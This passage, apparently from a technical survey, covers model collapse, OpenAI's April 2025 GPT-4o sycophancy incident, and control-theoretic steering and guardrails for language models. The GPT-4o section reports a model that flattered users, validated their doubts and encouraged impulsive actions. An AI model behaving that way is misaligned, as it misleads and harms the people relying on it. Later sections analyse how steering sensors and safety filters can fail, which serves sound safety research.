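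After 100 generations, the error is 100E in the first case and about 1.63E in the second. In the second case it can never exceed π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times E, even though the share of real data falls towards zero. The new errors from round i affect only one part in i of the accumulated data, so their contribution to the squared error shrinks like 1/i².

Their experiments mostly agreed. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but not when synthetic stories were added to the old ones. The larger training sets only partly explained this, because models trained on purely synthetic sets of the same size still got worse, though more slowly. With images of faces, adding synthetic data to the old data only slowed the decline. The later models still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

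### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers disagreed partly because they meant different things by "collapse". In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped increasing.

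The definition of collapse matters even for Shumailov and colleagues' bell curve. Its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit, but this average depends on rare runs in which the variance stays large. In almost every run, the curve shrinks to a point and stops moving. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens with high probability, because a developer of large language models trains only one sequence of models.

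Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, consider it unlikely that synthetic data on the internet will make future leading models useless, since developers keep old data, add new data and filter both. But they expect models to lose some rare cases, at an unknown rate, and warn that this could particularly harm minority groups. They calculate that, in the simple model with a fixed list of events, total collapse would take trillions of generations at the scale of today's text data. Rare events, however, can disappear in the first round.

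Training on all the accumulated data requires ever more computing power, so a developer may train on a sample of it instead. Test error seemed to level off in experiments of this kind, but at the time of their review, nobody had proved that it must.

In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) study several models that learn from one another. They draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output, and they count real data and models that never change as stable sources. A model collapses if its error eventually becomes arbitrarily large compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, they prove that this happens exactly when the model is in, or downstream of, a group that no stable source reaches.

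In one example, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on real data and the output of one of the three. The fourth model also collapses, however large its share of real data. With 90% real data, it picks up a tenth of the other model's error, which grows without limit, so its own error does too. In practice the collapse could take very long, because the fourth model picks up only a hundredth of the squared error.

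Adding a single link between models can also make a whole network collapse. In another example, a fixed model teaches four others, directly or indirectly, and none of them collapses. If the fixed model starts to learn from one of its students, it stops being a stable source and all five collapse, even though one of them still receives real data. Checking each model's own training set would not reveal this problem.

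Two difficulties remain in keeping such a network stable. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the studies of collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated with synthetic data. People can filter model output before it goes back into training, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites a result that interactions between models can weaken or even reverse the benefit. That paper also studies a loop in which a model's output changes its users' preferences, which then determine which output the next model learns from.

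### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User preferences played a part in the best-documented failure of this kind in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

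OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score each answer on, for example, whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

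Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward signal takes one point off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. A flattering answer still loses 0.6 points with one change and 0.2 with two, but it gains 0.2 with all three, so training starts to encourage flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so they were poorly suited to revealing a model that had learned to please its raters. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

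The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

These events and the list of changes are documented, but the explanation of the cause is partly inference. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account does not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, which would be the direct way to separate their effects.

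The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The incident covers only about one turn of the slow loop. OpenAI withdrew the model before a successor could learn from its users' ratings, so nobody knows whether the sycophancy would have grown, levelled off or faded.

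After the incident, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even based on testers' impressions, and to let some volunteers try certain updates earlier.

### Testing the long run

Tests before a release usually examine a model's answers at one moment, but some properties appear only over many rounds of the feedback loop. *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit for testing such properties in systems of several connected AI models and their users. It distinguishes two kinds of fairness among people who are alike in all relevant respects. Equal treatment means everyone has the same expected outcome in a single round, while equal impact means everyone has the same average outcome in the long run, regardless of how the system started.

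People can have equal chances of getting credit and still end up with unequal access to it over time. Suppose a bank tosses a coin to decide which of two identical customers gets a loan, and afterwards lends only to people who have repaid one. If both customers would always repay, each has a 50% chance, before the toss, of having credit in any given future year. But after the toss, the winner has credit every year and the loser never does.

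Equal impact therefore requires the system to be ergodic, meaning that it approaches the same long-run pattern from every starting state. The bank's rule is not ergodic because a refused customer can never get credit again. If a refused customer instead had a 10% chance each year of a new trial loan, and a borrower had a 10% chance each year of missing a payment and losing credit, both customers would have credit in about half of all years, whoever won the toss.

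For systems with continuous states, the toolkit checks for contraction on average. The system applies one of several rules at random at each step, and only their average effect has to be a contraction, so individual rules may push states apart. If one rule halves the distance between two states and another increases it by 20%, and both are equally likely, the average factor is 0.85 and the system is ergodic.

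Nazarov and colleagues describe the results as guarantees obtained before a system is used, but the toolkit estimates the factor by simulation, which can miss the pair of states for which the factor is largest. They acknowledge that the estimate is hard to scale. Methods with a known error bound can handle neural networks with depths and widths in the hundreds, while methods that work for any size have no such bound.

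The test also requires a model of how people respond. It assumes that they react to the system's output with certain probabilities and communicate with each other only in response to what the system tells everyone. The worked examples are small simulations, such as a loop with two groups of 20 people. Even a correct result would be only a first step towards fairness, because a bank that always refuses everyone is ergodic and affects all its customers equally.

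## Feedback controllers attached to a language model

A small controller attached to a language model can act while the model is writing, without changing its weights as retraining would. The controller measures some feature of the model's internal activity and adjusts that activity whenever the measurement leaves an allowed range. Control theory can guarantee much more about the measurement than about the text.

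### The smallest correction

After each layer, a language model represents every token as an activation, a list of typically several thousand numbers. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) describes a controller that acts on these activations. Its sensor measures one feature, such as how toxic the text is, by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with fixed weights. The user chooses the range in which this sum must stay.

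Inside the band, the controller does nothing. If the reading is too high, it adds the smallest change that brings the reading down to the upper limit. Write w for the weights, x for the activation, r = w·x for the reading and L for the limit. The correction u must satisfy

w·u = L − r.

Any part of u at right angles to w would make the correction longer without affecting the reading. The smallest correction therefore points along w, so u = cw for some number c. Inserting this gives c|w|² = L − r, and so

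u = (L − r)w / |w|².

For example, an activation with only two numbers, (0.4, 0.2), and sensor weights w = (3, 4) give a reading r = 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2. If the upper limit L is 1, then L − r = −1. Since |w|² = 9 + 16 = 25, the correction is −(3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16). The new activation is (0.28, 0.04), with a reading of 0.84 + 0.16 = 1, which is at the limit. The correction has length 0.2, whereas changing only the first number would have required a change of 0.33.

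Some sensors use an S-shaped curve to convert the sum into a probability. In that case, the controller converts the limit back to the scale of the sum before applying the formula. For example, a limit of 0.5% becomes ln(0.005/0.995), or about −5.3.

Many other steering methods add the same vector to every activation. If that vector lowers the reading by 1, it turns readings of −1, 2 and 5 into −2, 1 and 4. If the upper limit is 1, the first change is unnecessary and the last is too small. The feedback controller leaves the reading of −1 unchanged and lowers the other two to 1.

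The controller solves this problem separately at each layer. Finding the smallest total correction would require predicting how a change at one layer affects all later ones, which is too slow to do for every token. Correcting each layer separately may change more than necessary overall, but it keeps the reading in the band at every controlled layer.

### Effects on text

Cheng and Amo Alonso trained a separate sensor for each layer of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. For toxicity, they used 30,000 online comments that another program had scored. On comments held back from training, the sensors in the middle layers were right about 90% of the time. Accuracy was just over 80% for negative sentiment and almost 100% for telling English from Spanish.

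The controller kept the readings inside the chosen band, as the derivation guarantees. It controlled the text less exactly. Stricter limits steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative texts, but even the strictest did not eliminate them. The controlled text stayed about as fluent as the uncontrolled text, partly because the controller leaves acceptable activations unchanged.

Steering from English to Spanish worked best, at least on text like the training data. The table shows the average probability of Spanish that a separate language classifier assigned to the resulting text.

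| Source of the prompts | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

When Gemma failed, it often wrote in French or Portuguese. Its sensor had learned only to distinguish English from Spanish, so it may have given an acceptable reading for a Portuguese sentence.

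The choice of layers also matters. Controlling a single layer in the middle of Llama gave an average probability of 0.78. Controlling every layer raised this to 0.99, as did controlling all but the first eight. The text was less natural when every layer was controlled, with a perplexity of 21.5 as measured with another model, compared with 11.0 when the first eight were left out. The controller also worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property, so it is better at preventing such text than at recovering from it.

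### When the reading changes and the behaviour does not

The guarantee covers only the sensor reading. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that it also holds for the text if the reading equals the final text's score for every possible activation, which they acknowledge is rarely true. The condition must hold even for activations that never occur in ordinary text, because the controller may produce them.

In the two-number example, suppose the first number is twice the second in every training text. The weights (3, 4) and (8, −6) then both give a reading of 10 times the second number, because 3 × 2 + 4 = 10 and 8 × 2 − 6 = 10. A sensor with weights (3, 4) would therefore have perfect accuracy on the training data even if the behaviour depends on the weights (8, −6).

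At the activation (0.4, 0.2), the sensor reading and the true score are both 2. The correction moves the activation to (0.28, 0.04), where the reading is 1 but the true score is still 8 × 0.28 − 6 × 0.04 = 2. The sensor is wrong at the new activation, and the behaviour has not changed.

Testing the sensor on additional ordinary text would not reveal this, so designers have to test the behaviour with the controller on. The real sensors worked much better than this one, since the text did change in the intended direction.

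### The same controller on a robot

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Their sensor measures the average activation over all tokens. To shift this average by a given amount, the controller adds the same vector to every token's activation, which they prove is the smallest change that achieves the shift.

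They tested the model π0.5 on several choices. In one test on the real robot, it had to lift a mug of coffee by the handle, because gripping the rim put a finger in the coffee. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice, in 100 simulated runs for the bottle and 50 real runs for each of the other tasks. The "value vectors" come from an earlier steering method.

| Preferred choice | No steering | Prompt | Value vectors | Feedback controller |
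|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass, not plastic, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller added about 1% to the computing time. However, in the first two rows, about a quarter of the grasps were still wrong when the sensor reading was inside the band. The last two rows are less conclusive than they look, because a robot that chose the fork in 5.8% of runs would still have a 5% chance of making 50 correct choices in a row. The researchers also fitted the sensors to runs of the same tasks, so the results don't show how the controller would handle a different kitchen.

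Buurmeijer and colleagues make no claim of guaranteed safety. They suggest combining the controller with a filter on the robot's actual movements.

### Correcting an error that persists

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* defines the error as the difference between the average activations of two sets of texts, such as toxic and non-toxic ones. It treats the layers as time steps and analyzes how the error changes from one layer to the next. Common steering methods add a multiple of this difference at each layer. This is proportional control, which can leave a permanent error.

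A version with one number shows why. Let the error follow

e(k+1) = e(k) − u(k) + 0.1,

where u is the correction and 0.1 is a constant disturbance. With proportional control, u(k) = 0.5e(k), the error settles at 0.2. At that value, the correction is 0.1 and only just cancels the disturbance.

An integral term removes this remainder by adding a multiple of the sum of all earlier errors. If the multiple is 0.1, the error eventually goes to zero because the sum supplies the constant correction. The sum also causes overshoot, so an error that starts at 1 falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09, then continues to about −0.16 before it returns to zero. A derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, is meant to reduce such swings. The three terms together make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most common kinds in industry.

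In the paper's tests, a classifier judged 4.2% of Gemma2-2B's ordinary answers toxic, compared with 0.68% under a proportional method and 0.51% under PID steering. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 5.8%, 1.21% and 0.72%. PID's advantage over the proportional method is modest, given that results varied by about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points between runs. PID steering also slightly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 1.8 points for Gemma2-2B and 0.8 points for Llama3-8B.

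The stability proof for proportional-integral steering assumes that no layer enlarges an average error by more than a factor M, and that with the proportional correction this factor is at most q, where q is below 1. The proof also requires q + Mh < 1, where h is the strength of the integral term. In the one-number example, q = 0.5, M = 1 and h = 0.1, so the sum is 0.6 and the condition holds. The integral term cannot cancel disturbances in directions that the corrections do not reach.

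The PID controller calculates its vectors in advance from training texts. When the model writes a new text, the controller adds those vectors without measuring that text's error. The feedback therefore acts while the method builds the vectors, whereas LiSeCo reads each new activation. The theory also describes where the error settles after many layers, but a typical language model has only a few dozen. One of the paper's two demonstrations of this used an untrained network with 150 layers.

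### Guardrails that look ahead

Many guardrails classify a model's answer and block it if it looks harmful. This may be too late for an agent that acts in several steps, and refusing to act is not always safe. For example, a driving assistant that stops giving commands on a bend can cause an accident.

A control-theoretic guardrail uses a safe set, which contains every state from which some allowed sequence of actions avoids harm forever. A state can look harmless but lie outside this set because harm has become unavoidable.

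The doubling system from the first section is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1. If harm occurs when x goes above 5 or below −5, the safe set runs only from −1 to 1, because no correction can stop a state outside that range from moving further from zero.

The guardrail is a filter between the agent and the system. It accepts an action if the next state is in the safe set, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that keeps the state in that set. If x is 0.6 and the agent proposes u = 0.5, the next state would be 1.7. Refusing to act, with u = 0, would give 1.2, which also leads to harm. The filter substitutes u = −0.2, which gives exactly 1.

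Nobody can calculate the safe set of a language-model agent this way, so designers have to learn it from simulated experience. One approach is to train a program to estimate the smallest safety margin on the rest of the path if the agent takes the best possible actions. States with a positive estimate count as safe. In 2025, Pandya and colleagues used this approach to train guardrails for language-model agents in simulated driving and e-commerce. The guardrails steered the agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving task performance.

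The exact guarantee applies only if the filter has the true safe set and predicts the next state correctly. If a learned estimate is wrong, the filter may accept an action from which the system cannot recover.

In the robot experiments, Buurmeijer and colleagues tested a simple filter of this kind, requiring the robot to lift an object either by at most 10 cm or by at least 20 cm. The filter, which clipped the commanded movements, worked well for both limits, but the minimum height needed a safety margin of 4 cm. The arm can rise only a little in one step, so the filter had to start before the robot broke the rule. Generating up to 100 candidate movements and choosing the best one satisfied either limit in fewer than 10% of runs, because the model rarely generated a suitable movement.

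### Four nested loops

Activation controllers and action filters work at different speeds. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a generative model as four nested loops, each of which can have its own controller.

| Loop | What changes from step to step | What a controller can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Information carried along the text | How strongly earlier tokens influence later ones |
| Depth | Activations, from layer to layer | The activations, as in LiSeCo |
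| Generation | The unfinished answer | The choice of the next token |
| Interaction | The context after each answer or action | The next prompt or other intervention |

One step of an outer loop requires a complete run of the loops inside it. If a model with 32 layers writes a 100-token answer, one step of the interaction loop contains 3,200 steps of the depth loop. Training is a fifth, even slower process that changes the weights.

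In the depth loop, a controller can read and change the activations directly, whereas in the interaction loop it can read only the model's answers and influence the next one only through the context. Amo Alonso and Pavone therefore consider control at the interaction level a last line of defence.

They also warn that separately designed controllers may disturb one another. A depth controller has no information about a second controller that is choosing tokens, and a new prompt can change both controllers' target. They argue this from control theory and do not report an experiment with all four controllers.

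Two controllers that each work correctly can produce a bad result together. Suppose a depth controller keeps a formality reading at or below 1, while an outer program has a target of 1.5. After each answer, the program raises its request by the 0.5 shortfall. The answers stay at 1, but the request keeps climbing, to 2, 2.5, then 3. If someone raises the limit to 5 when the request has reached 4, the next answer jumps to 4. Control engineers call this integrator windup. One remedy is to signal the outer controller whenever the inner one has reached its limit, so that the outer one stops raising its request.

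When engineers nest one control loop inside another in a factory, they often make the inner loop fast enough to settle before the outer one acts. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose adapting such methods to AI. A language model completes its inner loops before each outer step, but all its layers can finish running without the correction having its intended effect.

### A stability budget for an agent

An agent can also supervise the controller of a physical process. It may retune the controller, switch to another one, rearrange its tools or change the goal. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, from March 2026, gives a condition under which such a system remains stable despite all these changes.

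The condition uses a function V, which measures how far the system is from rest. With a fixed controller and no delay, V must fall at a rate of at least γ. If a switch between controllers can multiply V by up to ν, and switches are on average T seconds apart, then V changes by a factor of at most νe^(−γT) from one switch to the next. This is below 1 only if γ is greater than ln(ν)/T. The other changes add further costs:

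γ > aρ + bη + βτ + ln(ν)/T + ln(ν_c)/T_c.

The agent retunes at a rate of at most ρ and changes goals and other design choices at a rate of at most η. The total delay is τ, and a, b and β convert these three quantities into effects on V. The last term is the penalty for rearranging the workflow, with its own factor ν_c and average interval T_c.

The terms for switching, retuning and delay must together stay within γ, so an agent that retunes faster or takes longer to respond must switch less often. In the paper's example, γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2, a = 0.8 and β = 2.5. Without retuning or delay, switches must be at least 1.3 seconds apart on average. With a retuning rate of 0.15, the minimum is 1.9 seconds for a delay of 0.03 seconds and 3.3 seconds for a delay of 0.1 seconds. If the delay exceeds 0.24 seconds, the delay term exceeds γ by itself and no switching interval satisfies the condition.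 A language model often takes longer than that to answer, so using one in this example would require a much slower physical process.

The paper's simulations use two variables and no language model. One run with slow switching settled, and one with fast retuning, frequent switching and a longer delay diverged. The paper concludes that the sign of the remaining budget is a reliable early warning of instability. But the paper's stability condition is only sufficient, so a system that violates it may still be stable.

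The stable run is probably an example of this. The value 0.609 omits a delayed feedback term in the simulated system. With that term included at zero delay, the state decays at a rate of only about 0.10 under one of the controllers. V is comparable to the square of the state's size, so it can decay at most about twice as fast, at a rate of 0.20. The retuning and switching terms alone add up to 0.32 in that run, which exceeds 0.20, so the theorem does not guarantee the run's stability.

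An agent can enforce a minimum time between switches by choosing one controller when a score rises above h and the other when it falls below −h. If the score changes by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds must pass between switches. With h = 1 and M = 0.5, this is 4 seconds. The method works for a score calculated from smoothly changing sensor data, but a language model's score can jump from one extreme to the other in a single step.

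The paper sets ambiguity in language to zero and leaves the treatment of ambiguity to future work. It also acknowledges that the constants may be hard to estimate for a language model. In the full theorem, the agent's memory converges to a resting value along with the physical process, but an agent's notes usually keep growing. If different agents handle retuning, switching and planning, none of them can check the shared budget alone.

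### What robust control would need

Robust control theorems require a state, a meaningful distance between states, and bounds on gain and error. The table shows how far three kinds of system meet these requirements.

| Requirement | Physical process with a language model as supervisor | Activations during one pass through the model | Agent that writes text and uses tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Measurable variables and the supervisor's context | Fully available | Transcript, files, websites and people, only partly observable |
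| Meaningful distance | Degrees or metres for the process | Easy to calculate, but loosely related to behaviour | No generally accepted measure |
| Bound on gain | Often measurable for the process | Possible to calculate, but may be too large to be useful | No useful general bound |
| Bound on error | A filter can enforce limits on commands | Sensors have average accuracies, not worst-case bounds | Unknown for rare and new situations |

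Small changes of the same size to activations can have different effects, even though activations look like the easiest case because a program can read and change them exactly. In the example with the weights (8, −6), the correction of length 0.2 did not affect the behaviour, but a different change of the same length would have lowered the score by 2.

Gain is a particular problem once the model chooses a token. Suppose two possible next tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and the model always picks the more likely one. A change of 0.2 percentage points can reverse the choice, and a different token can lead to a completely different answer. The closer the two probabilities are, the smaller the change needed, so the gain from probabilities to text is unbounded.

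One way to avoid the jump is to sample tokens at random and treat the probabilities as the state. A small change in the probabilities then causes only a small change in how often each token appears. But the guarantee would then apply to averages over many runs, not to the single answer a user receives.

### Treating the model's errors as disturbances

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue for control theory by comparing generative models with jet engines and chemical plants. Engineers made these machines safe without a complete theory of what happens inside them, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them through feedback. Training cannot cover every situation a model will encounter, but a controller can respond to the situation it measures.

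The analogy with physical control systems is weaker for sensors. A thermometer in an engine still measures temperature after the controller changes the fuel supply, but the controller's correction may cause a sensor fitted to a model's activations to stop measuring toxicity. Formal control can't solve this problem by keeping the sensor's reading in a narrower band.

Another approach is to treat the language model's errors as a bounded disturbance, without modeling its internal workings. Suppose a process follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d(t), where d is the effect of the model's errors. If d always lies between −1 and 1, x eventually stays within about 2 of its target. The bound holds for every sequence of errors within this range, including errors the model makes deliberately to cause harm. This is a strong argument for using the method in alignment, because the proof requires no assumptions about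 the model's goals.

The bound on d must hold, however, and a language model may make larger errors in unusual situations. If the error can be as large as 1 + 0.4|x|, the state may drift as far as 10 from the target, because 0.5 × 10 + 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. If it can be as large as 1 + 0.6|x|, the state has no bound. Because the error now depends on the state, it is part of the feedback loop, as the input error was in Doyle's example.

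A low average error cannot replace the bound either. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a huge error at each step, independently of the other steps, an agent that takes 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of making at least one.

Designers can sometimes build the system so that the bound always holds. In the dairy barn from the section on agent teams, a simple program could reject any fan setting outside a safe range. The theorem then covers even the worst sequence of permitted settings, if the model of the barn is accurate enough. This method is much harder to apply to an agent that writes emails or software, because a limit on length or vocabulary would still allow a harmful instruction of ordinary length in ordinary words.

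## Understanding a model and steering it: editing and steering experiments

The controllers in the previous section need a sensor whose reading corresponds to the behaviour people care about. Finding one takes some knowledge of the model's internals, but researchers disagree about how much. Experiments since 2023 suggest that explaining part of a model and changing its behaviour are less closely connected than many researchers had assumed.

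### Explaining, steering and resisting

A one-line chatbot program that answers every message with "Please call the office" is completely transparent, but nobody can steer it because its reachable set contains only that answer.

The opposite case is a system that follows

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t),

where f is a huge neural network that nobody can explain. If the operator has a copy of f, can measure x and can choose any u, then u = z − f(x) brings the system to any target z in one step. The operator has to run f but doesn't have to understand it. GenCtrl, the sampling method from the section on prompts, needs even less, because it treats the model as a closed box.

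Making a system more robust to disturbances can also make it harder to steer. In the system x(t+1) = cx(t) + u(t) + d(t), the operator's input u and the disturbance d both stay between −1 and 1. If c is 0.9, a constant disturbance of 1 eventually shifts the state by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Adding feedback that lowers c to 0.1 reduces this shift to about 1.1. But it also reduces the largest shift the operator can produce from 10 to about 1.1, because u and d enter the system at the same place and the feedback counteracts both.

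Engineers avoid this problem by giving the operator a separate input that sets the feedback's target. A thermostat counteracts the cold from an open window, but its user can still change the temperature by turning the dial. A language model has no such separate input if the operator's corrections arrive as text in the same conversation as hostile instructions. Training the model to ignore the hostile text may then make it less responsive to the operator too.

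### What inputs reach and outputs reveal

Observability has a rank test much like the one for controllability. Suppose a linear system follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) and its sensors measure y(t) = Cx(t). The successive readings are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. An observer can recover an n-dimensional starting state exactly when the rows of

C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹

together have rank n. Exchanging rows and columns, which a superscript T marks, turns these into Cᵀ, AᵀCᵀ and so on. That is Kalman's controllability test for a system with Aᵀ in place of A and Cᵀ in place of B. So one system is observable exactly when its mirror image is controllable, and this is the duality that Kalman found.

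For example, suppose two components shrink by factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per step, and one sensor measures their sum. If the readings are 3 and then 1.8, the components must have started at 2 and 1. If both factors were 0.5, the second reading would be 1.5 no matter how the 3 was divided between the components, so the readings could not determine their starting values. Similarly, one shared input cannot steer identical components independently.

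Kalman's 1963 paper also combines the two tests. In suitable coordinates, the state of any linear system splits into four parts, some of which may be empty.

| | Sensors reveal it | Sensors do not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs reach it | The operator can steer it and check the result | The operator affects it without seeing the effect |
| Inputs do not reach it | The operator can only watch it | The operator can neither steer it nor watch it |

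Only the part in the upper left determines how a system that starts at rest responds to its inputs. Tests that apply inputs and record outputs therefore miss the other three parts, and those parts can be dangerous. Suppose a system has a variable h(t+1) = 2h(t) + u(t) that doesn't affect the output. After a single input of 1, h reaches 512 within ten steps, while the outputs still look normal. A sensor on h would add a row to C and expose the growth.

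A company that runs its own language model can record every activation, so it has little trouble with observability, but it still has trouble with interpretability. The reverse is true of a combination lock, because a diagram fully explains the mechanism but you can't see the positions of the wheels from outside.

Controllability and observability do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but interpretability does. If we replace the state x by Tx, where T is any invertible matrix, both rank tests give the same result. However, the new state may consist of mixtures such as 0.6 × temperature + 0.8 × humidity, which mean little to people. Much interpretability research is a search for coordinates that people can understand.

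### Where a model stores a fact and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no evidence that knowing where a language model stores a fact helps in choosing where to edit the model to change that fact.

They located facts with Causal Tracing, an existing method. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The method then copies activations from a few neighbouring layers of the undisturbed run into the noisy one. If the probability recovers, those layers carry the information.

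They made the changes mainly with ROME, which alters one weight matrix in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. The rewrite score measures how much the probability of the new answer rises, as a share of the largest possible rise. An increase from 1% to 90% scores about 0.9.

The main test covered 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could reproduce. ROME and a related method usually edit layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many facts in other layers, such as 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 still succeeded, with an average score of 99%. The correlation between a fact's tracing result and edit success was slightly negative at that layer (−0.13) and close to zero at most others.

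Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and tracing explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

These figures are less decisive than they look because average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Experiments with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, provide better evidence. Across all these combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly in an artificial task that copied the tracing procedure, where the edited model had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt.

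One possible explanation from Hase and colleagues is that information builds up over many layers and a strong edit at one layer outweighs the rest. For example, if layer 17 adds 3 points to the score of "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds 5 points to the score of "Rome" can still make the model answer "Rome". They also point out that tracing and editing are different tasks, because tracing restores information in a damaged run, while editing has to override it in an intact one.

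Even in a fully understood system, the best place to measure can differ from the best place to intervene. In a one-way chain of three components, for example, a single input affects all three only if it enters at the first, while a single sensor has to be at the last to pick up signals from all of them.

The experiments used two older models and short English prompts about simple facts, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably improve editing eventually.

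### Judging explanations by what they can change

In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues proposed testing interpretability methods by intervention. If a method links a feature of the activations to a concept, changing that feature should change the output accordingly. They compared four methods in one framework, which translates activations into readable features, edits a feature and translates the result back. The table is based on the summary in the Digital Data Design Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Understanding and Control*.

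| Method | Source of the features | Effect of editing them |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Each feature is a token in the model's vocabulary; no training | Among the most reliable, but the list of features is fixed |
| Tuned lens | The same, with a trained conversion step | Among the most reliable |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network learns a large dictionary of features | Less reliable; the features are hard to label |
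| Probe | A simple classifier for each chosen concept | Less reliable, because classifiers pick up accidental correlations |

The lenses may have an advantage here because their features are already output words. Bhalla and colleagues also measured whether the text stayed coherent, since a strong edit can produce the desired concept but make the rest of the text incoherent. Ordinary prompting still directed the model's behaviour better than any of the interventions.

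Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, reached the same conclusion in a larger comparison. Their benchmark starts from a description of a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tests whether a method can detect the concept in a text from the model's activations and whether it can make the model bring the concept into its answers. They used two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts per layer.

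For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, based on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a single low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. The researchers chose the strength of each intervention using half of the test instructions and measured the score on the other half.

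Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means, a much simpler method. Difference-in-means adds a multiple of the difference between two average activations, as the common steering methods in the previous section do.

Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but prompting was better at producing it. The only method acting on activations that was competitive at both tasks was a new one that Wu and colleagues had trained for both together.

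Bad labels may have lowered the sparse autoencoders' scores. AxBench took its concepts from feature labels that other researchers had generated automatically with language models. A feature with the wrong label would fail the test even if it steered the model well towards something else.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this possibility on the larger Gemma model. They labelled features with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. A feature active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, gets that label. They discarded features that scored low on a measure of steering ability, kept the 50 best matches from the rest, and chose a separate strength for each. These features steered almost as well as AxBench's reference for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but less well than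 prompts.

This is only a partial defense of sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that were likely to steer well, but a user who wants a particular concept can't switch to one that is easier to steer toward. They also note that the comparison with prompts can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

### Features that look alike

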